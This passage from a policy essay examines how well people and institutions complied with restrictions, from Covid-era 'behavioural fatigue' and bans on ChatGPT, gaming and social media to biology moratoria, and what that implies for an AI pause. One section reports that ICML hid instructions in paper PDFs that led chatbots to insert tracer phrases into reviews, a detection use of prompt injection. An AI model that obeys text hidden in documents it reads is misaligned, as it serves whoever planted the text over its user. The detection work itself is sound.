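The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry led by Baroness Hallett, took evidence on these events in 2023. According to one witness statement it published (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), the initial delay in locking down was due to fears of behavioural fatigue, which arose from the influence of "nudge" thinking. On this account, officials who regarded human reasoning as hopelessly biased came to see the public as part of the problem. This may be unfair to nudging as a method because, as Harvey points out, advice to delay a lockdown is not a nudge.

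Graham Medley, who co-chaired the committee of epidemic modellers, described its links with SPI-B as "non-existent initially". The modellers needed an estimate of how long people would comply, and SPI-B's behavioural scientists could have told them how little anyone knew about it.

Hallett (2025) found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, published in November 2025, that SPI-B had been under-used. The government had removed communications from the group's remit when setting it up, and separate behavioural and communications teams worked in the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street. This sometimes led to a fragmented approach and "a lack of accountability with regard to advice", for which she gave behavioural fatigue as the example. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had already raised concerns that the government was not using SPI-B's predecessor effectively.

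Hallett's finding covers how the advice reached ministers, but not how much it delayed the lockdown. Pagel thinks the idea of behavioural fatigue was a myth. But SAGE itself recommended a lockdown no more than a week before 23 March, so she thinks the belief in fatigue probably delayed serious consideration of a lockdown rather than causing scientists who wanted one to be overruled.

Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* reports that the Inquiry also found SAGE's experts cautious about lockdown. Containment had failed by 12 March, but the scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* attributes the slow response to poor information, limited testing and a lack of urgency, and does not mention fatigue. Some ministers and advisers might have waited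 just as long if they had never heard of behavioural fatigue.

Hallett did conclude in the Inquiry's report that rule-breaking in Downing Street, and the failure to deal with it quickly, "significantly increased the risk of people not complying", according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. Pagel writes that Fancourt's team had found a strong association between lower compliance and the loss of trust after Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, travelled across the country while ill. The warnings of March 2020 were about the public's patience, and nobody seems to have forecast how the government's own conduct would affect compliance.

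### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry concluded that the compulsory lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to the modelling it relied on, this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by about 23,000. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had earlier made a similar estimate of 20,000 lives saved, though two models can share the same mistakes.

Critics attacked the figure at once. The Spectator Australia's *Covid report* (2025) said that modelling doesn't establish anything. UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had refused to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. The first objection would rule out every estimate of a lockdown's effect, including an estimate of zero, because nobody can observe a lockdown that did not happen and any estimate therefore needs a model. The second is more serious, because whether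 lockdowns reduced deaths depends on how much the legal order added to what people were already doing.

By 23 March the government had been advising people to avoid contact for a week. If many had already changed their behaviour voluntarily, a compulsory order on 16 March would have added less than a model of an unrestrained epidemic implies. The Inquiry thought that if the advice had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. The estimate also depends on how fast the virus was spreading. In a week, infections multiply by about 5 if they double every three days, but by only 2.6 if they double every five. The count stops in July, although people who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the winter.

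The figure also depends on a compliance forecast. To estimate how many people would have died if lockdown had begun earlier, a modeller has to assume how well the public would have obeyed it, which was the point in dispute. The later data make high compliance a reasonable assumption, but no one could observe compliance with a lockdown that didn't happen.

Even if the figure is exactly right, it counts deaths caused by the delay, not by the belief in fatigue. If there was a 10% chance that the government would have acted a week earlier without this belief, the expected number of deaths from the belief would be about 2,300. At 50%, it would be 11,500. The evidence does not settle which probability is closer to the truth, but an unsupported claim about human nature could have had a high expected death toll even if it probably changed nothing.

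### A forecast with authority but no author

Whitty is an epidemiologist and infectious-disease specialist, and Vallance's background is in medicine and pharmacology. Neither was an expert on how long people obey rules, but they led SAGE together. Whitty also confirmed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023) that his post is professionally independent. Viewers of the press conferences could not tell, and ministers may not have known, whether fatigue was a finding of behavioural science, a judgement by SAGE or a doctor's impression of his patients.

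The forecast was also too vague to score. It was badly wrong if it meant that most people would give up within three weeks, but right in many countries if it meant that people would keep their distance somewhat less after six months, so critics and defenders of the advice can both cite good data. The decision depended on a third version, that an earlier start would cause more deaths through lost compliance than it would prevent, and nobody seems to have written that down with a number that others could challenge.

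None of this shows that the behavioural scientists would have forecast compliance better. Psychologists who predicted social trends that spring did no better than chance, and the April 2020 claims that Ruggeri and colleagues later checked were much more cautious than a forecast of how many people would obey. The signatories made their strongest point by asking what the evidence was, which required no forecasting skill, and the honest answer was the one in SAGE's minutes.

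The case also can't show how often officials underestimate the public. It is famous because the forecast was controversial and many people died. If officials somewhere correctly rejected a rule because nobody would obey it, there was probably no inquiry or open letter. The case shows that an untested forecast can reach a government with the authority of science behind it, but one case can't supply a base rate for compliance with AI restrictions. The British public's willingness to stay at home is not evidence that companies would obey a training ban. According to Fancourt's research, the public's main reasons for complying were care for others, social responsibility, a shared identity and trust in the government.

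The closest equivalent in AI policy would be the argument that governments should delay a pause until models are more dangerous, because companies and voters will tolerate only a short one. That might be true, but its supporters would have to say how quickly they expect compliance to fall and why waiting would do more good than harm. In 2020 the government could have tested such a claim by imposing restrictions and watching for signs of fatigue. Smith and colleagues' surveys, with about 2,000 people in each round, had begun on 2 March, a week before Whitty spoke.

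## What the public says and does when a technology is restricted

In the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the US government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it, according to CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*

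People's behavior when governments restricted ChatGPT, video games, social media and smoking is better evidence of whether they would obey an AI restriction than these figures are. A government might still take the figures as a sign that people would obey.

### How wording changes support for a pause

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from the summer of 2025. Respondents were told that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on developing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". About 67% supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. The question did not include any costs or alternative policies.

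Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
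| A temporary ban, or no rules | 63% | 17% |

A campaigner for a ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters preferred one, while an opponent could report that only 21% did. The full report of the poll, AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), includes a cleaner test that kept the wording of the ban the same. Support for banning local data centers was 57% when the alternative was building them without AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was building them under safety standards.

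Campaigners can also combine survey answers that imply very different rules. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and published a summary titled *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Someone who wants regulation might still be angry about a prohibition.

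These poll questions are about what governments or companies should do. Hardly any respondents could train a frontier model, so a halt to large training runs would not require them to change their behavior. Their support could still help the halt last, because elected politicians are more likely to keep a popular law. A limit on using chatbots would be different, since millions of people, including many respondents, would have to change their habits.

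### From intentions to behaviour

Even people who say they will do something often don't, a pattern called the intention–behaviour gap. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, measured it by combining 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with a control group, but behaviour changed by only 0.36, a little over half as much. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

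Intentions had less effect on behaviour when people had little control over it, as with British workers who could not afford to self-isolate, and when it could become a habit, as daily chatbot use easily can. An opinion about a law is also less closely tied to behaviour than an intention is, because somebody may approve of a speed limit without deciding to drive more slowly.

The gap between what people say and what they do can also help a government. People who oppose a rule and would never have changed their behaviour voluntarily may obey it once it is in force.

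### Adults who lost access to an AI tool

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns. The order applied to OpenAI, which complied by cutting off users in Italy. The order did not forbid Italians from reaching the site by other means. The authority lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns.

Some people in Italy seem to have tried to get around the country's 2023 block on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on a scale from 0 to 100. They averaged about 21 points higher than expected over the week. Use of Tor bridges,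 which are hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by roughly 9%, while use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

Neither measure shows how many people got back into ChatGPT. Google's scale records relative interest, not numbers of people, and someone who searches for a VPN may never install one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the first paper, calls the evidence of circumvention "tentative".

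The two papers differ on how much the block disrupted work. The first covered about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among those who belonged to an organisation, the chance of releasing new software fell by about half for two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had probably lost time getting around the block. The second paper used better data on more than 36,000 users and found no overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, while experienced ones resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

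Italian developers warned in April 2023 that the block severely threatened their competitiveness. The first week's results do not support that warning, although a week is too short to judge. They are also weak evidence about compliance. Output could have held steady because programmers evaded the block, switched to tools that remained available, such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, or did not yet find ChatGPT very useful.

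Employers' restrictions apply to the users themselves, and many users break them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by putting sensitive company information into public tools, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

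The true figures could be higher, because some people will not admit to breaking rules even in a survey. But some employees who hid their use of AI may not have broken any rule, since only about two in five employees said their workplace had a policy on generative AI. The interviews took place around the end of 2024, when far fewer people used AI at work than do now.

### Children, game companies and social media platforms

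From November 2019, China's government required game companies to stop under-18s from playing online at night or for more than 1.5 hours a day (three hours on public holidays). Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, tested the rule with records of seven billion hours of play from Unity, which makes software for building games. They classed an account's play as heavy in any week when it was used for more than four hours a day on six days.

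In July 2022, before they obtained the data, Zendle and colleagues registered a plan to follow 10,000 individual accounts and predicted that the rule would reduce heavy play. Instead, the share of accounts that played heavily in an average week rose from 0.77% in the 11 weeks before the rule to 0.88% in the 11 weeks after. After an adjustment for the usual decline in play over time, the odds of heavy play in this sample were 25% higher once the rule was in force. The rule probably did not cause the increase, since heavy play rose at least as much in several countries without it, including Belgium and Sweden.

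Other commentators had suggested that children would borrow adults' accounts or use VPNs. The results seem to support them, but the records did not include players' ages. Tencent, one of China's largest game companies, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of heavy players and all of them had obeyed, the overall rate of heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Even if their share had been three times as large, the rate would have fallen only to about 0.62%, and a rise in heavy play among adults could have hidden the change. Zendle and colleagues still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation, but their data would look much the same if most children had obeyed.

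Tencent seems to have enforced the limits, judging by its own figures. Minors' share of playing time on its games fell to 0.7% in September 2021, when the government cut the limit to about three hours a week. But that share counts only accounts registered to minors, so it leaves out a boy who plays on his grandmother's account. The Unity records come mostly from small companies' games, and Zendle and colleagues suggest that heavy players may have moved to these from the large companies' games. Inspectors can watch Tencent closely, but they would struggle to check tens of thousands of small developers.

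Australia's under-16 social media ban offers newer data, including children's ages. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Children and their parents face no penalties.

Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to the first figures from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*). Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, was "very pleased". The number of accounts was more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 15. A child can have accounts on several platforms, so the total did not show how many children had lost all of theirs.

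eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) counted children instead. It surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the ban, and about 1,000 of them again in March and April. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about a fifth. The follow-up figure comes from 803 children, as EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reported.

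Several headlines made the ban look like an almost total failure. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported that 81.5% of children in the same survey had recently used a restricted platform. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) reported 78%, from a survey by the research company Pureprofile, and *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media* (Cornell, 2026) reported an even higher figure. These surveys measured use, but the law restricts accounts. Several platforms let people watch without an account, so a child who watches YouTube without logging in adds to these percentages even though nobody has broken the law.

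Most of the children who kept accounts did not need a workaround. Of these children, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had wrongly estimated their age. Some had acted to get around the ban, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over, but few had used a VPN or their parents' help. A forecast of widespread VPN use would therefore have been wrong about how children kept their accounts. eSafety suggests that children may have had little need for such methods. VPN use might rise sharply if platforms began to check everyone, so the low figure is not evidence that children are willing to obey the ban.

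The platforms' checks were also weak. In the Pureprofile survey, only 31% of children had ever had a face scan to estimate their age, and close to half of those had passed as older than 16. Some platforms let children repeat the same test until they passed, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). If platforms had scanned every child who had an account before the ban and half had passed, about 26% of all children would still have had accounts.

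The main reason children no longer had accounts was that platforms had deactivated them, according to the *Survey Report* for eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026). The regulator surveyed 898 parents in January and February. Few families seem to have chosen to close accounts themselves, although about two-thirds of parents supported the ban both before it began and three months later.

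Inman Grant's tone had changed by March, when she said that some platforms "may not be doing enough to comply with Australian law" (eSafety, *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). In June, the government proposed a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns the existing maximum in about two hours. In October, the communications minister announced plans to sue over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat (The News International, 2026, *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*).

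Courts have not yet decided whether these platforms broke the law. A company that took reasonable steps would have complied even if many children deceived it, so the share of children with accounts does not directly measure companies' compliance.

Neither side seems to have published a numerical forecast that could be checked against these results. In October 2024, more than 140 Australian academics and other experts signed an open letter that called a ban too blunt an instrument. Pureprofile concluded from its survey that many of the concerns people had raised beforehand "have materialised". Inman Grant had promised less than full compliance, predicting "friction" and an "important normative change" in eSafety's *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age*.

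There is some evidence for the change in norms. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to follow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. If children join social media mainly because their friends are there, a decline in use could eventually reinforce itself, as in Granovetter's threshold model. But about three-quarters of children still think most of their peers use it. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who did not know it rose from 23% to a third.

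The government defended the social media ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is reasonable for a policy that aims to reduce average harm, but not for one that a single breach could defeat.

### A strict ban that people obeyed

On 29 March 2004, Ireland banned smoking in almost all enclosed workplaces, including pubs. Publicans' organisations had campaigned against the ban and called it unworkable, and only 13% of smokers had supported a total ban in pubs.

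Most Irish businesses complied with the smoking ban, although some publicans had called it unworkable. Fong and colleagues (2006) interviewed several hundred Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it began. The share who had noticed people smoking on their last visit to a pub fell from 98% to 5%. In restaurants it fell from 85% to 3%, and in other workplaces from 62% to 14%. Smokers in the United Kingdom, which did not yet have such a law, reported much smaller changes. Irish inspectors found that about 94% of the premises they visited in the first year were complying.

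Irish smokers became more supportive of the pub smoking ban after they had begun complying with it. Their support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and 83% said the law was a good or very good thing. Anyone using a poll from before the ban to predict compliance would have badly underestimated it. In Australia, most parents supported the social media ban throughout, but after three months the number of children with accounts had fallen by only a fifth.

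### Why people obeyed some rules and evaded others

| Rule | Who had to obey | Could others see a breach? | Legal alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish smoking ban | Publicans, employers and smokers | Yes, immediately | Smoking outside | Almost everyone obeyed |
| Italian ChatGPT block | OpenAI | Yes, the site would still work | Other AI tools | OpenAI obeyed, and some users probably got around the block |
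| Chinese gaming limits | Game companies | Only by checking who was playing | Games without an online service | Tencent reported a large drop, but children's total play is unknown |
| Australian account ban | Platforms | Only by checking ages | Watching without an account, or other apps | The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth |
| Employers' AI policies | Employees | Rarely | Approved tools, where available | Almost half of employees admitted breaches |

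Irish smokers who defied the smoking ban in pubs did so in front of staff and other customers, any of whom could object. The publican could spot a cigarette without any technology and could be fined for allowing it. By contrast, an employee can paste a company document into a chatbot without colleagues noticing.

Legal alternatives can make a rule easier to obey. A smoker who steps outside gives up very little, and the air in the pub stays clean. But an alternative can also defeat a rule's purpose. An Italian who switched from ChatGPT to Claude broke no rule and stopped giving OpenAI personal data, which was the authority's concern. If the aim had been to keep people from relying on chatbots, the same switch would have defeated it. Forecasts for AI restrictions therefore need to include what people will use instead. If a law banned teenagers from companion apps but not from general chatbots,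 they could all comply and might still spend just as long talking to AI.

Putting the duty on companies gives a regulator fewer parties to watch. This works well when one company can switch off a service, as OpenAI did in Italy, but less well when a company has to pick out forbidden users from millions of permitted ones, particularly if it earns money from the forbidden users. Irish publicans also worried that the smoking ban would lose them customers, but they could see who was smoking, and a smoker who left would have found the same rule in the next pub.

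Five cases are too few to separate these influences. The Irish smoking ban differed from the others in visibility, alternatives and duties. People may also have thought it fairer, because smoking in a pub harms the staff, whereas few teenagers would think their Instagram account harms anyone else.

The cases suggest forecasting the behavior of companies and users separately. Suppose a government sets an age limit for companion chatbots, companies check 60% of under-age users, and half of those pass the check. The 40% who are never checked keep their access, as do the 30% who pass, so the limit removes only 30% of under-age users. If the companies checked everyone, it would remove 50%, even though the children were no more obedient. Platforms in Australia checked few teenagers, so a forecaster who knew exactly how determined teenagers were to keep their accounts, but not how few would be checked,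 would still have been badly wrong.

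## How researchers have kept to moratoria and research rules

Some AI restrictions would bind researchers directly. The British bill, for example, would make it a crime to work on automating AI research. Biologists have been asked several times to stop promising experiments, and they mostly stopped, but hardly anyone was checking. When a conference did check on AI researchers in 2026, it caught hundreds of them breaking a rule they had accepted.

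### The recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses would infect laboratory workers, because *E. coli*, the species most laboratories used, lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy.

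The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments was voluntary and lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, concluded that the work could go on under strict guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, says more cautiously that there were no known violations. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a biologist could have broken the moratorium undetected.

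One breach of the later guidelines stayed hidden from the public for months. In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes with a plasmid that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, had not yet certified. They had apparently confused a committee's provisional approval with certification. One of them, Axel Ullrich, learned of the mistake on 4 February but did not destroy his bacteria until 19 March, after his department head had spoken to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only when a journalist reported it in September. Further facts emerged in a patent lawsuit nearly two decades later.

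Cook-Deegan knew of only one deliberate breach of the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as chair of his department and lost several grants.

Cook-Deegan thought that biologists complied at first because they believed the danger was real, and later because they realised that a breach could lose them the public's trust and threaten the research. He doubted that they would have put up with much stricter rules. It was one thing to slow down for a few laps, he wrote, and "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine". Distillations reports that James Watson, who had helped to write the Berg letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The episode is fairly good evidence that scientists will stop for some months while their colleagues work out safety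 rules, but much weaker evidence about compliance with an AI ban that has no end date.

### Two halts to virus research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

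The pause lasted a year, and Epstein mentions no breach. But the researchers who had agreed to the pause also decided when to end it, and they did so in January 2013, before the United States had finished its new rules. According to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Fouchier said he would restart the part of his work not funded by NIH within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American agencies. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks.

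The US government imposed the next halt in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. People often call this gain-of-function research. Officials expected the review behind the pause to take 12 months, but NIH lifted the pause only after 38 months, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records.

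The US government's 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research was only partly binding. The government stopped existing work that it paid for through contracts, but the pause was voluntary for scientists with existing grants, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). NIH identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and asked the scientists in charge to assess whether it did.

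EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 officials asked EcoHealth whether its research fell under the pause. It replied that the viruses it planned to build were very unlikely to cause disease, and the officials cleared the work based on what it had told them, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024). If a new virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, they required EcoHealth to stop those experiments and tell NIH.

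In August 2021 EcoHealth submitted a progress report that was nearly two years late and described an experiment that might have exceeded the limit. HHS found no evidence that EcoHealth had notified NIH. EcoHealth denied that the virus had grown too much and said that it had described the same experiment in an earlier report, but NIH's experts thought the earlier report probably described a different one. The Wuhan laboratory's notebooks might have settled the question, but NIH never received them. The late report covered a period after the pause had ended, so the dispute is about the condition, not the pause. In *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, the HHS inspector general also blamed NIH for giving EcoHealth little guidance on the condition and not following up on the missing report.

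The rule that replaced the pause required the department to review any project likely to create an especially dangerous virus. The department reviewed four projects in seven years. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them may have misunderstood the definition or worked at the same institution, but if not, the rule missed most of the research it was meant to cover.

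A ban on automating AI research would have a similar problem. Developers already use AI to write much of their code, and if they could decide which of this work the ban covered, official records might show full compliance while automated research continued.

### Gene-edited babies

*Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* recounts that an international summit declared in 2015 that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with editing embryos intended for pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. A UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium the same year. On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, he said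 more gene-edited children were on the way.

*The trust game* points out that no international system existed to monitor this kind of research. But secrecy does not fully explain what happened, because many in the international research community knew of He's intentions, according to *Making sense of it all*. His case suggests that engineers' willingness to report forbidden work, which supporters of an AI ban hope for, is unlikely to be enough unless the engineers know whom to tell and someone has the power to act.

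A forecaster who expected researchers to follow the 2015 consensus because they had kept to the 1974 moratorium would have been wrong. *Trust in Science*, written before He Jiankui's experiment, found that the two debates had developed in much the same way, from informal discussions to a published call for a ban and then a conference. But the Berg letter asked scientists to stop particular experiments for a limited time, while the 2015 summit set conditions that an ambitious researcher might persuade himself he had met. Many more people could probably edit an embryo in 2018 than could splice genes in 1974, and any one of them could break the consensus.

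### AI researchers as peer reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI conferences, relies on researchers to review one another's papers. In 2026 it had two policies for reviewers. One banned any use of language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. ICML says it had also warned reviewers that it might reject all their own papers if they failed in their duties.

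To check compliance, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF for a language model to include two phrases, picked at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. Human readers would not see the instructions, but the phrases would probably appear in the reviews of anyone who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer. A person then checked every suspicious review.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of a conference caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model despite agreeing not to. They found violations in 795 reviews, and 51 of the reviewers had used a model in more than half of their reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers because of the violations.

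The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but the rate of violation under the ban was higher, because the total includes reviews under the permissive policy. If half of all reviews had been under the ban, the rate would have been about 2%. The true rate was probably higher still. Agarwal and colleagues say the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period, was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless users. A reviewer who asked a chatbot for criticisms and then rewrote them would probably have escaped detection.

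These researchers could have chosen the permissive policy, and cheating put their own papers at risk, yet hundreds broke the ban to save themselves some work. So AI researchers who accept a rule will not necessarily all follow it. But the rate of cheating is a poor guide to how many would break a training ban, because a reviewer can cheat alone in a few minutes, whereas a large secret training run would need the help of many colleagues.

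### What AI employees have asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures.

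None of the signatories promised to stop work. They asked a government to create an option for later, and some might oppose using it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Signing was also fairly safe for many of them, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). People who hesitate to put their names to a request may well hesitate to defy their managers.

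The letter is better evidence of how staff would view a law. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, so they have a reason to welcome a rule that binds every company. On Tyler's account, that should make them more willing to obey it. But a company planning a secret training run could try to staff it with people who had not signed the letter.

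### A pledge to stop if others do

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory make the same pledge. They could take leave, or stay at work but refuse to do anything except safety research. Their names would stay secret until enough people had signed. Until then, a website would show the number of pledges at each laboratory without naming the laboratories. The idea came partly from synthetic biologists' recent decision to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

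This is still only a proposal. Nobody has chosen N or K or collected any pledges.

In Granovetter's threshold model, a halt can fail because nobody wants to go first. The pledge avoids this problem, since nobody has to stop until enough others have agreed. But it requires N pledges at each of the proposal's seven laboratories, so a shortfall at one would prevent the halt. If N were 100, and six laboratories had 500 pledges each while the seventh had 99, nobody would stop. The seven include Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose employees might attract the Chinese government's attention by joining. In the United States, foreign researchers on some work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

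Even if enough people pledged to walk out, some might stay at work, because a pledge is only a stated intention and nobody could enforce it. A walkout might also achieve less as AI takes over more of the research. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. The proposal's author agreed, in a reply to a reader, that researchers may be losing their chance to have a major impact.

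The pledge could still help forecasters if it never took effect. Its totals would show how many people at each laboratory say they would risk their jobs for a pause, which "Pacing the Frontier" did not cover. A low total would be harder to interpret, because some supporters might not trust the website to keep their names secret.

### Small communities and public money

Biology's moratoria may be a poor guide to AI because they involved small communities that depended on public funds. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how leading biologists could spread word of the Berg letter at two scientific meetings in 1974 before it appeared in print. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant-DNA projects and could withhold funding from anyone who broke the guidelines. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want them to go faster. Roughly 40% of the American stock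 market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

In biology, whether work could continue depended partly on who funded it. Fouchier's work with private or foreign funding could restart while NIH-funded work stayed frozen. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, and the work moved to private clinics. Cook-Deegan quotes a congressional agency's finding that, by refusing, the government had lost its most direct way to influence the field. An AI pause that applied only to government-funded research would leave the leading companies free to continue.

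But privately funded laboratories voluntarily followed the recombinant-DNA guidelines, even though the technology was becoming commercially valuable. University scientists can also ignore restrictions, as He Jiankui did.

The objection is strongest against expecting AI companies to stop voluntarily, and weaker against a law that threatens prison, because such a law does not depend on control of research grants. Having few parties to police may also make such a law easier to enforce. Perhaps a dozen companies can train the most advanced models, fewer than the number of virologists who joined the 2012 pause.

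### What one defector can do

| Restriction | Known breaches | What one breach could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | None | Infect laboratory workers or the public, as biologists then feared |
| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | None reported | Start a pandemic if the virus escaped |
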